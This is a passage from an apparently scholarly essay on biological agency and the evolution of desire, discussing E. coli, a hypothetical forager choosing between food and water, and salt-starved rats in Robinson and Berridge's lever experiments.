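In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue that identifying agency with robust goal-directedness is too permissive, and they cite Barandiaran and colleagues among those who do so. They point out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable behaviour. The thermostat is an unfair example to use against Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, because its parts don't sustain one another and its goal comes from outside. The flame is a closer case, but a defender could reply that it doesn't change how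 it interacts with its surroundings when the wax runs low. Similarly, a weakening hurricane doesn't turn back towards warm water. *E. coli*, in contrast, tumbles more often when its surroundings stop improving.

López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish cells from flames by whether they make their own constraints, the relatively lasting structures that channel faster processes. A cell makes its enzymes and membrane, but a flame doesn't make its wick. A hurricane is harder to classify because its winds help build the ring of cloud through which they rise.

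Their wider aim is to prevent agency from being "an unexplained primitive". They object to treating it as something that simply comes with life, and cite *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, which describes the self-activity of organisms as a primary and obvious experience that mechanistic thinking has obscured. In their own theory, three terms that often run together have separate definitions:

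- Autonomy is a system's regeneration of the constraints it needs to continue, while it takes in matter and energy from outside.
- Goal-directedness is a bias in its activity towards states in which it can survive.
- Agency requires an internal organisation that adjusts the system's interaction with its environment in the light of possible futures, before they arrive.

They add a fourth condition, open-endedness, for systems that can also change what they sense, what they can do and what counts as relevant to them.

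*E. coli* is autonomous and, on the whole, goal-directed, but it is unclear whether it anticipates anything. It swims towards sugar before it is starving, as if preparing, but it does this by responding to changes over the last few seconds, which doesn't require it to represent a future meal. López-Díaz and Gershenson propose an index of anticipation. It starts with a prediction of what a system will do, based on its present stimuli, its surroundings, its history and how close it is to dying, and measures how much the prediction improves when we add internal variables that "encode or approximate" possible futures. The chemical groups on the cell's receptors record past concentrations, so they would add little to a prediction that already included the cell's history. Ordinary chemotaxis might therefore score close to zero, in which case *E. coli* would have goals without being an agent. The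 index also depends on what "encode" means, which is at least as hard to explain as "norm".

### A machine that sets its own goals

Agency might also require a system to choose its goals. In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) distinguish four kinds of system: those that pursue a goal, those that switch between goals, those that generate goals, and those whose acts are determined by laws of their own. They model the last kind. They think a system can start an act without a regress if the cause arises inside it, whether or not the system also produces its own boundary.

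The model has two levels. The lower level contains physical quantities, such as the strengths of connections in a brain, which determine a set of mathematical functions. The upper level contains a list that specifies which equation these functions should satisfy. The lower level adjusts to reduce the error in that equation, and a separate law changes the list from time to time.

For example, suppose function X multiplies a number by m, and Y adds k. The list includes the equation XY = YX, which means that the order of the functions should make no difference. Starting from a number d, the two sides are m(d + k) and md + k, and the error is their difference, (m − 1)k. If m is 2 and k is 3, the error is 3. The lower level can remove it by changing m to 1 or k to 0. If the upper level then chooses another equation, the system has a new goal, much like a thermostat that resets its own dial.

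Ohmura and colleagues say that the "I" that starts an act is the law that changes the list. But a computer has to store the list, so the list is independent of the physical quantities in the lower level but not of physics. The law could also select equations at random, and nothing would go wrong for the machine if it never satisfied them. They admit that it is "not yet fully clear" how a system could determine meaningful goals internally. *E. coli* has the opposite limitation. An individual cell can starve if it doesn't find food, but it can't decide to pursue something else.

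### Testing for agency

DiFrisco and Gawne doubt that biologists can test whether all organisms have agency, in the sense of a capacity for goal-directed self-determination that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They argue that persistence and plasticity don't reveal an organism's goal, because animals also tend towards death with persistence and plasticity, and death isn't their goal. They think biologists can identify a goal only from evidence about selection or, in a few animals with complex brains, about mental states.

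They also discuss *E. coli*'s lac operon, a group of genes that the cell switches on when lactose is present and glucose is scarce, so that it can digest the lactose. Biologists can explain the switch by a network of genes with two stable states, and its usefulness by natural selection. Both explanations lead to testable models. Someone could call the switch a decision, though nobody uses that word when a heated fluid switches between stable patterns of flow.

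DiFrisco and Gawne also object to claims that the whole organism controls its parts, because an experimenter can't disturb the whole without disturbing some part. This is a strong objection to treating the whole as an additional cause, but a weaker one against Barandiaran and colleagues, who define agency by how the parts depend on one another. DiFrisco and Gawne accept that such dependence exists, but suggest that biologists can explain it without mentioning agency. That is true of any successful reduction, and it doesn't show that there is no agency. Water exists even though chemists can describe it entirely in terms of molecules.

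The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, accuses them of having "tilted at a broad target", though he agrees that the bold claims they attack would need strong evidence. The word can also be useful without naming an extra cause. Bourrat and Barron (2026) say in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* that explanations by goals can be shorter than detailed ones and can suggest hypotheses about how something works. A biologist who sees *E. coli* swim towards an unfamiliar chemical might guess that it is food and look for the enzymes that digest it. Adler's results show that this guess could be wrong and that the biologist could check it.

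López-Díaz and Gershenson respond to the demand for tests by proposing experiments on self-maintenance. A researcher would remove a structure that seems to belong to the organisation and see whether the organisation replaces it. If someone breaks off the flagella of *E. coli*, the cell grows new ones, whereas a thermostat doesn't replace its broken thermometer. Such an experiment can show that a cell repairs itself, but not that repair is a success for the cell, because someone who regards survival as just another fact would expect the same result.

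DiFrisco's remaining worry is that "agency" is a psychological concept, and that applying it to all life risks implying a hidden self-awareness (Quanta Magazine, 2026). But Moss (2024) explains in *Concepts of Agency* that the philosopher Samir Okasha recognises a range of concepts, from movement with an internal source to the expression of a prior intention, with concepts in between that involve some norm. *E. coli* could belong in the middle of this range without being aware of anything. Its sugar receptors act on its motors through a short chain of proteins, and no part of that chain has to represent food as something to get.

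## The hungry and thirsty forager: why desires might have evolved

A bacterium can manage with a short chain of proteins between its receptors and its motors because it can only swim on or tumble. A small mammal can do much more, and most of what it does prevents it from doing something else at the same time. Suppose it is hungry and thirsty, with berries on one side of a clearing, a pond on the other and a fox nearby. If hunger and thirst each controlled its legs directly, they would pull it in opposite directions. Something in the animal has to determine which way it goes, or whether it goes at all. A desire could do this, but a fixed set of reflexes and drives might do it with fewer resources.

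Sterelny (2001), in *The Evolution of Agency and Other Essays*, complained that theorists had treated belief and preference as a package, as if explaining why one evolved would explain the other. He thought an animal could have belief-like representations of its surroundings while a simple hierarchy of drives moved it to act. We would then still have to ask "what use is a utility function?" (A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers.) He answered at greater length in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003). Spurrett (2015), in *The Natural History of Desire*, sets out that answer step by step and disputes it.

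### From the cockroach to the reed warbler

Sterelny's account of belief begins with a detection system, a mechanism that responds to one cue with one kind of behaviour. A cockroach runs when hairs on its head detect a gust of air, which may come from a striking toad. Browne explains in *The Evolution of the Human Mind* that some ants carry away dead nestmates when they detect oleic acid, which forms in decaying ants. Such mechanisms take few resources to build and run. They work well in what Sterelny calls a transparent environment, where simple cues reliably indicate the things that matter to the animal.

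An environment is translucent if the cues an animal can detect correspond only in complicated ways to what matters to it. An environment is hostile if other organisms make the cues misleading. A firefly that finds mates by their flashes may fly to a predator that flashes in the same pattern. Ants that recognise intruders by their lack of the right chemical signals will tolerate, and even feed, beetles that mimic those signals.

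Selection can improve a detection system by making it respond to several cues together, which Sterelny calls robust tracking. Reed warblers, for example, have to tell their own eggs from those that cuckoos lay in their nests. They use an egg's size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether a cuckoo has been nearby. Selection can also give an animal several possible responses to the same thing, which Sterelny calls response breadth. An animal that has noticed a predator might flee, approach it, or go on feeding while keeping watch.

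An animal with both improvements has what Sterelny calls decoupled representations. Like beliefs, these internal states track something in the world but don't have the function of producing any particular behaviour. If the forager's representation of the fox is decoupled, it can affect whether the animal runs, hides or takes a quick drink. Sterelny doesn't claim that every hostile environment produces such states, since selection favours them only if their benefits outweigh their disadvantages and suitable variations arise.

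Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, agrees that decoupling was a crucial step but doubts that response breadth is the right test for it. A vervet monkey that spots a martial eagle may hide, prepare to fight or just become more alert. But perhaps it has separate perceptions of a distant eagle and a close one, and each triggers a single response. Papineau suggests looking for a perception that leads to different actions depending on the animal's motives. For instance, an animal that sees a fruit tree may sit in its shade if it is hot or climb it if it is hungry.

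This is a better test because the animal sees the same tree both times, so finer perceptions can't explain the difference. But it also means we can't identify belief-like states without mentioning motives, which is the lesson Lewis drew about belief and desire. So an evolutionary account of belief already needs some explanation of what moves an animal to act.

### Why thirst might be enough

Sterelny thinks the argument for belief-like states doesn't extend to desires because an animal's internal environment is transparent, meaning that it gives more reliable signals than the animal's surroundings do. A predator gains by hiding its approach, but the parts of a body survive and reproduce together, so none of them gains by sending the others false signals. When an animal loses water, its blood becomes more concentrated, and this side effect can serve as a signal to drink. Over many generations,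 selection should make such signals clearer and the systems that monitor them more efficient.

If the signals are simple and reliable, an animal can respond to each need with a drive, just as the cockroach responds to a gust of air. When drives conflict, a built-in hierarchy can determine which one it acts on. The forager might always flee before it drinks and drink before it eats. Sterelny asks what an animal would gain by acting on preferences about drinks instead of on the sensation of thirst.

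Sterelny does think some animals have preferences, meaning representations of goals in the outside world that an animal can use to work out what to do. He attributes them to hominids and perhaps a few other species. Preferences allow an animal to pursue things that bring no immediate pleasure, to learn new wants, and to cope with needs its ancestors never had. They also help with goals that no simple signal identifies. *Drives and Preferences* (2005), a blog post on Sterelny's argument, gives his example of social status among primates. The situations that raise an animal's status share no pattern of sensations, so a simple drive has nothing to respond to. Even in humans, though, Sterelny thinks preferences control only part of behaviour, and he doubts that the preferences people ascribe to each other correspond even roughly to brain states.

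Papineau finds the line between drives and preferences much less clear. He cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patient Elliott, who had lost his emotional reactions and could spend half an hour on an everyday choice without making it. This suggests that even sophisticated preferences need some link to feeling. Having a goal in the outside world doesn't distinguish preferences from drives either, since the male sex drive aims at impregnating a female and not just at lowering the male's hormone levels. Many birds and mammals, not only primates, can also acquire new wants. If an animal regularly passes a landmark on its way to food, the landmark becomes rewarding in itself.

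Papineau's last objection concerns conflicts between motives. Sterelny thinks that in a system of drives, only the strongest drive affects behavior, while an animal with preferences can take its weaker motives into account. He describes sparrows that recruit others when they feed at a risky-looking site, which shows that both hunger and fear affect their behavior. Papineau replies that an animal that can eat and watch for predators at the same time has no reason to act on only one motive. It must do so only if the two motives require incompatible movements, and the same is true of an animal with preferences.

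Matthen, in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, rejects the contrast for hunger. He argues that hunger is itself a desire to eat, one that doesn't derive from any other desire, so if we call the forager hungry, we are already saying that it has a desire. He also describes energy regulation as a strategy directed at the future, so an animal doesn't eat merely to correct a shortage it already has.

### A perfect gauge and two ponds

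Spurrett accepts most of Sterelny's account of belief and argues that the same reasoning applies to motivation. Even without deception, internal signals can be hard to interpret. To tell whether the body needs warming, the brain has to combine signals from warmth and cold receptors, which are spread unevenly over the skin. The human nose has about eight cold receptors for every warm one, the cheeks and chin have about four, and the lips have hardly any cold receptors. Some signals arrive late, and more accurate monitoring takes energy. Artificial sweeteners also stimulate receptors whose function is to detect sugar.

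*The Descent of Preferences* (Spurrett, 2018) adds that there is some conflict within the body. An animal's genes don't always benefit from the same outcomes, and other organisms living in its body may benefit from altering its signals.

The sweetener is a weak example, because it gives false information about what is in the mouth, which Sterelny could treat as part of the outside world. The delay between drinking water and absorbing it is a better example. Thirsty animals usually stop drinking before most of the water has reached their blood. If they relied on the concentration of their blood alone, they would drink too much, so thirst has to combine signals from several parts of the body. But this shows only that a good thirst drive must be complicated, not that thirst must be more than a drive.

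For the stronger argument, Spurrett grants Sterelny that an animal could read its own bodily states perfectly. A forager that knew exactly how thirsty it was would still have to choose between a small pond nearby and a better one beyond the fox. It may not even need a pond, because most food contains water. Similarly, a cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer. These actions differ in the energy and time they take and in how dangerous they are, and being eaten once does far more harm than often being a little hungry. Whichever action the animal chooses, it also gives up whatever else it could have done.

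A fixed hierarchy ignores most of this. If thirst always takes priority over hunger, the forager will leave berries at its feet to fetch a drink it hardly needs. Spurrett compares such a hierarchy to a ranking in which the smallest amount of one good outweighs any amount of another. Deciding this way is quick, but the animal misses many worthwhile trades. Selection does produce simple hierarchies where they work well enough. Some sea slugs eat almost anything they come across, including eggs, but while laying their own they release a hormone that stops them feeding, so they don't have to put a low value on their eggs.

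Sterelny's *Thought in a Hostile World* has a section called "The Forager's Dilemma", but Spurrett (2013), in *Important Sources*, complains that Sterelny never clearly defines the dilemma and says surprisingly little about its economics. The economist Lionel Robbins described economic problems as problems of allocating scarce means that have alternative uses. The forager's legs are such a means, because it can't walk to the berries and the pond at the same time.

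Spurrett thinks preferences evolved to solve this problem. In his sense, a preference is a state inside the animal that represents the expected value of an action in the present situation. Expected value is an average weighted by probability. A bush that has eight berries half the time and none otherwise has an expected yield of four, which is more than a bush that always has three. Thirst raises the value of walking to the pond, and the sight of the fox lowers it. The animal needn't represent any goal or be conscious of these values, and people may not know their own.

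Spurrett defends leaving goals out by saying that Sterelny set the standard for desires too high. He thinks the core of the everyday idea of desire is that we want things to different degrees and do what we want most. This captures the strength of a desire but not its object. Finding water satisfies a forager's desire for water, but nothing satisfies a number attached to the movement "go left". Spurrett accepts in the 2018 paper that having preferences is less demanding than having desires. His argument therefore explains why animals would compare their options, but not why some animals represent what they are after, which was Sterelny's question.

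### Five thousand reflexes or three weights

In *The benefits of rule following*, Schulz (2013) also thinks Sterelny did not make clear what animals gain and lose by having desires. He contrasts animals that react by reflex with animals that consult explicit representations of what they ought to do, and he counts the latter as having desires. An animal that relies on reflexes has to memorise which action goes with each state of the world, whereas one that can follow a rule does not.

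The saving can be large. Suppose the forager distinguishes ten levels of hunger, ten of thirst, five distances to the berries and five to the pond, and registers whether the fox is present. That makes 10 × 10 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 5,000 situations, so a table of reflexes needs 5,000 entries. The animal could instead work out two values:

berries = 2 × hunger − 3 × distance to the berries − 8 if the fox is present

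pond = 2 × thirst − 3 × distance to the pond − 8 if the fox is present

The animal then does whichever has the higher value, or stays under a bush if neither is above zero. This rule has only three weights. If hunger is 7, thirst is 5, the berries are at distance 4 and the pond is at distance 1, the berries score 2 and the pond scores 7, so the animal goes to drink. If the fox appears, the scores fall to −6 and −1, so the animal stays under the bush. But if its thirst were 9, the pond would score 7 even with the fox there, and the animal would go to drink.

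Rules are also easier to extend and correct. If the animal had a third need with ten levels, and the place where it could meet that need might be at any of five distances, the table would grow to 250,000 entries but the rule would grow by only one line. If foxes became more dangerous, so that the last weight should be 12 instead of 8, an animal with the rule would have to change only one number, while one with the table would have to replace 516 responses.

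Schulz says that avoiding the table can be adaptive but need not be, and that whether representations make decisions easier depends on the case. Using a rule might have several disadvantages. Applying a rule takes calculation, whereas looking up a response takes one step, and the fox may pounce before the animal has finished. The nervous system also needs extra machinery to store and apply the rule. An error in one of the rule's weights spoils hundreds of responses, while a bad entry in the table spoils only one. A rule would save nothing for an animal like the cockroach, which has to respond to one cue in one way.

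An animal without desires would also do better than the calculation suggests. Suppose one nerve carries a stronger signal as thirst increases, another carries a stronger signal as the pond gets further away, and a third becomes active when the fox appears. If the first excites the circuit for walking to the pond and the other two inhibit it, the circuit adds up the pond's score, with the strengths of the three connections as the weights. A similar circuit can do the same for the berries, and the more active circuit can move the legs. This animal behaves exactly as the rule prescribes without consulting a table or an explicit representation of what it ought to do, just as a heater works without representing the equation for its output. So the 5,000 situations explain why selection would favour systematic responses, but Schulz needs a further reason why the rule should be explicit.

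### Trading water for food without a common scale

The rule puts hunger, thirst, distance and danger on one scale. Some neuroscientists think any animal that chooses in an orderly way must use such a scale. When Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover let rats choose between a sugar solution and rewarding electrical stimulation of the brain, the rats traded one off against the other. They concluded that the utility of competing resources "must be represented on a single, common dimension". Spurrett makes the weaker claim that a common scale is one good way to choose efficiently. He adds that no concrete quantity, such as calories, could serve as the scale, because an animal is sometimes short of water or time instead.

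The word "must" is too strong, because an animal can trade off needs without a common scale. For example, it might flee when danger passes a threshold, and hunger might raise that threshold. A hungry animal would then take more risks than a well-fed one, although nothing in it compares the value of eating with the value of safety. Spurrett accepts that animals may switch between broad kinds of activity in this way, and that they may have the time and brainpower for only a patchwork of partial comparisons.

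Papineau's point about combining motives also helps here, but it doesn't cover every case. Suppose thirst is 7, hunger is 6, no fox is around, and the animal can go to a bare pond at distance 2 or a pond with berries on its bank at distance 4. On thirst alone, the near pond scores 8 and the far pond 2. When hunger is included, the near pond still scores 8 but the far pond scores 14. The two motives favour different destinations, so the animal can't simply follow both. A winner-take-all system would send it to the near pond, whereas a circuit that added the effects of thirst and hunger would send it to the far one. Such a circuit has something like a common scale for these two needs, though perhaps not for anything else.

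An animal that compares resources two at a time can lose out if its exchange rates are inconsistent. Suppose it treats one unit of water as worth two of food, one of food as worth three of salt, and one of water as worth four of salt. It swaps one unit of water for four of salt, then the salt for one and a third units of food, then the food for two-thirds of a unit of water. Each swap is fair by the animal's own rates, but it ends up with a third less water. If the other two rates stay the same, it can avoid this loss only by treating one unit of water as worth six of salt. All three rates would then fit a single scale, and an observer could describe the animal's choices with a utility function. But the animal might not represent that scale anywhere, so consistent choices alone can't prove that it does.

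Recordings of brain activity provide more direct evidence. Michael Platt and Paul Glimcher trained monkeys to choose between targets by looking at one, and rewarded them with juice. Before each eye movement, activity in the cells representing a target varied with the reward the monkey could expect for choosing it. Platt and other colleagues later found that such cells reflected the value of social rewards as well as drinks. In people, activity in a region called the ventral striatum varies with money, food, pain and reputation, according to studies Levy and Glimcher reviewed in 2012.

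This makes it quite likely that many choices share a common scale. But an animal may also pay more attention when more is at stake, so experimenters have to separate value from attention. The scale, if it exists, is also imperfect. Spurrett points out that the brain saves capacity by encoding quantities relative to a shifting baseline. As a result, adding a poor option that nobody would choose can change how clearly the brain distinguishes two good ones.

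### Values before beliefs

Spurrett, in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, argues that preferences could have evolved before belief-like states. His main evidence comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science in which a program learns which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. Suppose a thirsty animal comes to a fork, where it gives turning left a value of 0. It turns left and finds a pond, which gives it a reward of 10 units. It then raises the value of turning left by a fifth of the difference between the reward it got and the reward it expected, from 0 to 2. The same reward on the next two visits raises the value to 3.6 and then 4.88. If the pond dries up, the value falls again on later visits.

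This kind of learning is called model-free because the learner has no separate representation of how actions lead from one state of the world to another. It learns that turning left is good, but not that there's a pond on the left. Programs that learn this way can approach the best possible solution to some problems. Spurrett takes this as proof that preferences can be useful without decoupled representations. Real brains seem to do something similar. Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported in 1997 that dopamine cells in the midbrain responded to unexpected signs of a coming reward but not to the delivery of a reward the animal already expected.

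Computer programs have no bodies to manage, so Spurrett adds an argument about limbs. An animal with a separate appendage for every task would be enormous and would rarely use many of its parts. Real animals use the same limbs for several tasks, so a dog can't walk and scratch itself at the same time. Its nervous system therefore needs junctions that settle which task controls the muscles. The physiologist Charles Sherrington called the last of these the "final common path". The junctions could use fixed priorities, but they would work better if the more valuable movement won. The cells that reflected expected rewards in the monkeys belong to circuits that settle such conflicts between eye movements.

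An obvious objection is that the learner at the fork must recognise it, which could already count as a simple belief. Spurrett replies that recognising something while it is present is much less than having a belief, because a belief can affect what an animal does when the thing is absent. This standard is reasonable, but he sets a much lower one for desires, which on his account need not represent anything absent either. If we hold both to the same standard, the animal at the fork has both a primitive belief and a primitive desire, or neither. By Papineau's test, it may even have a decoupled representation, since the sight of the fork could send it left when it is thirsty and right when it is hungry.

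Spurrett also finds it hard to see how belief-like states could have come first, because representing the world is useless unless it affects what an animal does. But Sterelny proposed that such states evolved in animals that already had drives. A forager that remembered where the pond was, and walked there whenever thirst took priority in a fixed hierarchy of drives, would benefit from its memory without having preferences. Spurrett's argument therefore rules out beliefs evolving without any motivation, but not before preferences. Spurrett claims only that preferences could have evolved first, not that they did.

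### Bears, ropes and unfamiliar situations

The three accounts credit different animals with desires largely because they mean different things by the word.

| | Sterelny | Spurrett | Schulz |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state is | A representation of a goal, used to work out what to do | The expected value of an available action | An explicit representation of what the animal ought to do |
| Main advantage | Pursuing goals that no simple signal marks | Comparing actions with different costs and returns | Avoiding a long list of separate responses |
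| Which animals have it | Hominids, perhaps a few others | Many vertebrates, insects, crustaceans, and octopuses and their relatives | Those for which rules save more than they cost |

An animal could fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. A bee that learns which flowers are worth visiting has preferences in Spurrett's sense, even if it can't work out a new way to reach a goal. So Spurrett's longer list of animals doesn't refute Sterelny's.

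To support Sterelny, we would need an animal that finds a new way to reach an outcome while getting no cue or reward from it. A commenter on *Drives and Preferences* suggested bears in California as a possible case. They have learned to look for the ropes that campers use to hang food out of reach, and to climb the trees. The commenter thought the bears might do this without representing any goal, but the blogger couldn't see how else to explain their flexibility. Papineau's landmark example suggests how this could happen without a goal. If bears have repeatedly found food near ropes, the ropes may have become rewarding in themselves. It would be much harder to explain a bear that climbed the right tree the first time it saw a rope. Researchers have tested a similar possibility in rats that need salt for the first time.

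Brain activity would support Spurrett's account if it tracked the expected value of quite different rewards, and if experimentally altering that activity changed which action the animal takes. Correlations alone can't show that the animal uses these signals to choose.

Schulz's account suggests testing animals in unfamiliar situations. An experimenter could let a forager learn what to do in a few hundred of the 5,000 situations and then present the rest. An animal with a separate response for each situation would have learned no response to the new ones, while an animal with a rule would respond sensibly at once. But the three-nerve circuit would also pass this test. To find out whether the animal consults an explicit rule, the experimenter would have to look in its brain for something that encodes the rule and that different circuits can use.

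### Needs, values and purpose

All these explanations use words that seem to imply purpose. Sterelny's drives signal needs, Spurrett's preferences represent values, and Schulz's desires represent what an animal *ought* to do. Papineau defines a motivational state as one whose function is to produce a definite effect, such as food or warmth. If we can explain these words only by saying what the animal wants, these evolutionary explanations of desire are circular.

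We could try to define value in terms of the body's condition. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) proposes a model that combines learning from reward with keeping the body stable. In a simple version of this idea, a drink is valuable to the extent that it brings the body's water closer to a set level. This explains why water is worth more to a thirsty animal without mentioning wanting. But a set level is like a thermostat setting, and a body could have one that killed it. To say that the animal *needs* water, we have to add that it will die without it.

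Survival can't be the whole standard, because animals also do things that shorten their lives. Male *Antechinus*, for example, mate themselves to death. Spurrett defines an action's efficiency as how well it serves the organism's goals relative to its costs, and says it doesn't matter much whether the overall goal is reproduction or a mixture of survival and reproduction. The choice matters here because "goal" is one of the words we are trying to explain. He can avoid the circle by replacing "goal" with "fitness". An action's value is then how much it raises the animal's expected number of surviving offspring, which biologists can estimate without knowing what the animal wants. Economists have used the same idea to model how selection might shape people's utilities.

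Knowing what helps the forager reproduce isn't enough to determine what a signal in its brain represents. Suppose someone sweetens the pond with saccharin and the animal values the water as it would a sugary drink. The signal is mistaken if its job is to represent how much the drink contributes to fitness, but accurate if its job is to represent sweetness. We can't find out which job it has by measuring how it rises and falls, because it does the same in either case. As with the bacterium's sugar receptors, we can look to the signal's selected function for an answer, without assuming that the animal wanted anything. This works if the animal's ancestors passed on this way of valuing drinks because sweet things usually gave them energy.

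## The salt-starved rat: what an evolved desire is for

Salt is a better test than saccharin of what an animal's evolved wants are for, because a rat's reaction to salt can reverse overnight. Rats normally find very salty water disgusting, but they seek it out when their bodies run short of sodium. Wild animals often run short, but laboratory rats get plenty of sodium in their food, so an experimenter can observe a rat's first shortage.

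### A disgusting lever becomes attractive

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained twelve rats in a chamber where metal levers slid out of the walls. One lever always came out, with its own sound, just before a salt solution flowed into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube. The solution was 9 per cent sodium chloride, about three times as salty as seawater, and the rats gaped in disgust. A second lever came out before a pleasant sugar solution, and a third before nothing. The solutions arrived whatever the rats did. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

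After at least fifty pairings of lever and solution, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone, which together produce a strong appetite for salt by the next day. The researchers then presented the levers without the solutions, so no rat could discover that salt now tasted good. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats went to it within seconds and grasped, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever, which already attracted them, did not increase, and they still ignored the third lever.

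Later that day, the experimenters let the salt solution flow again. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste something good, and these rats did so forty times as often as on any earlier day. Signs of disgust fell by more than half. Overnight, the rats drank an average of 20.7 millilitres of a weaker salt solution, compared with 2.7 millilitres in their normal state. Several days later, when their sodium had recovered, they partly went back to avoiding the lever, although they had not tasted the 9 per cent solution since the test.

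### What the rats had to learn

These rats had never been short of salt, so they could not have learned from experience that salt relieves a shortage. Some mechanism that makes salt attractive when sodium is low must therefore develop without that experience. But rats don't inherit information about metal levers. Each rat had to learn that this lever signalled a salty taste, and it learned this while it still found that taste disgusting.

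Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, proposed a formula for combining what an animal has learned with its present state. In the version that Robinson and Berridge apply to the salt lever, it is roughly

attraction = r + log κ + γV.

Here r is the value the rat has learned, κ (kappa) depends on the current state of its body and brain, and γV is the discounted value of whatever comes later. Suppose we ignore the last term and give the lever a learned value of −2. In the rat's normal state κ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the lever's total value stays at −2. If a sodium shortage raises κ to 20, its natural logarithm is about 3, and the total value rises at once to about +1.

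A single κ for the whole brain would also raise the third lever's value from 0 to 3, but the rats ignored that lever. So κ has to depend on what a cue predicts. The formula doesn't explain how the brain connects a shortage of sodium with the memory of a salty taste, which is the part the rats didn't have to learn.

Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that training with the sugar lever may have helped, by getting the rats used to finding a lever attractive. This is less of a worry given earlier experiments without levers, described by Zhang and colleagues, in which sodium-starved rats drank a bitter or sour liquid that they had previously tasted mixed with salt, even when it no longer contained salt.

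In other experiments that Robinson and Berridge discuss, though, rats in their first salt shortage did not perform actions that would have got them salt until they had tasted it again and found it good. A cue for salt can apparently attract a rat before the rat treats salt as worth working for. If so, approaching the lever may not require the rat to represent a goal, and it would not settle whether drives could do the same job.

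### Wanting, liking and the neurons for salt

Robinson and Berridge use "wanting", in quotation marks, to mean something narrower than desire. It is incentive salience, which makes a cue hard to ignore and draws an animal towards it. "Liking" is the immediate pleasure of a taste, which they measure by the movements of a rat's face and paws. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) treats the two as separable from each other and from learning. An influential earlier review, *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998), argued that the brain chemical dopamine produces incentive salience, rather than pleasure or learning about rewards. Their evidence included an experiment in which they depleted rats' dopamine.

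In the salt experiment, wanting and liking changed together. Over 80 per cent of the rats even made "liking" movements before any salt arrived, near the end of the lever's appearances. The experiment therefore shows that a rat can want something it has only ever disliked, but not that it can want something it would dislike on tasting it.

The brain's response also depended on both the lever and the shortage. In a separate group of 21 rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that nerve cells make after strong activity. When rats short of sodium saw the salt lever, Fos in one part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, was 1,700 per cent above its normal level. A shortage without the lever produced smaller increases in fewer regions. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), dopamine neurons become less active than usual when a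 rat with enough sodium tastes salt. After a shortage, the same taste makes them more active than sugar does.

Two hormones, aldosterone and angiotensin II, help trigger salt appetite. *Signal Transduction of Mineralocorticoid and Angiotensin II Receptors in the Central Control* (2021) reviews evidence that together they make animals keener on salt than either does alone. Angiotensin II also excites thirst neurons in a small part of the brain called the subfornical organ. In 2015, Yuki Oka and colleagues switched on a group of neurons there in mice that had already drunk their fill, and the mice promptly started drinking again. In 2019, Oka's laboratory reported that neurons in the mouse brainstem similarly drive salt intake. Tasting sodium rapidly reduced the activity of these neurons, but delivering sodium straight to the stomach did not.

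If the taste of sodium is enough to quieten the appetite, as this last result seems to show, perhaps a salt-starved animal wants the taste rather than sodium balance or survival. It can't want the lever, because the rats lost interest in it when they recovered, and a bitter drink could take the lever's place.

But the event that stops an appetite need not be what the appetite is for. Thirst also stops early, and we don't conclude that people only wanted wet mouths. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies Keramati and Gutkin's set-level model of reward to salt, and its simulated rats start to drink less before they reach the set level. A brain that regulates sodium balance might use taste as an early estimate of how much sodium the body will absorb, so we can't tell from the neurons whether the animal wants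 the taste or the balance.

### Effects that selection favoured

An alternative is to ask what the appetite evolved to do. The heart, for example, pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Pumping is its selected function because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and so helped spread the genes for building hearts, while thumping contributed nothing. The function depends on what earlier hearts did, so a damaged heart that can't pump still has this function but fails to perform it. Selected functions require no designer, since selection needs only inherited differences that affect reproduction.

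Ruth Millikan and David Papineau used selected functions to explain what mental states are about, an approach called teleosemantics. Millikan treats a representation as a message between a producer and a consumer that selection or learning has fitted to each other. *Teleosemantics* (Papineau, 2016) illustrates this with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. One of these calls makes monkeys look up, which helps them only if an eagle is near. The call therefore means an eagle, even if clouds and aeroplanes set it off more often than eagles do.

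*Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) describes Papineau's version of the account, in which a desire is satisfied by the effect it has the biological purpose of producing. This is the effect for which natural selection, or learning during the animal's life, favoured that type of desire. Papineau then defines beliefs in terms of desires. If my desire for food and some belief together send me to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge, because that is the condition under which going there will satisfy the desire.

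This account must also explain the rats' attraction to the lever, even though no ancestor of theirs profited from approaching levers and they themselves had learned only that this lever preceded something nasty. Millikan argues that a mechanism can pass on its function to new products. If a chameleon's skin turns a shade of brown that no chameleon has shown before, the shade still has the function of matching the branch, because selection favoured a mechanism that matches whatever is behind the animal. Similarly, selection could have favoured a mechanism that makes signs of salt attractive, whatever they happen to be. Approaching this lever would then have the function of getting the rat to salt, even though it had never done so for any rat.

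### From the tongue to the offspring

It is less clear which effect of the appetite is its object. When the appetite worked in ancestral rats, it had a series of effects:

1. Signs of salt became attractive.
2. The rat walked to the salt.
3. It tasted and swallowed the salt.
4. Its gut absorbed the sodium.
5. The sodium in its body returned to a healthy level.
6. The rat survived.
7. It had more offspring than it would otherwise have had.

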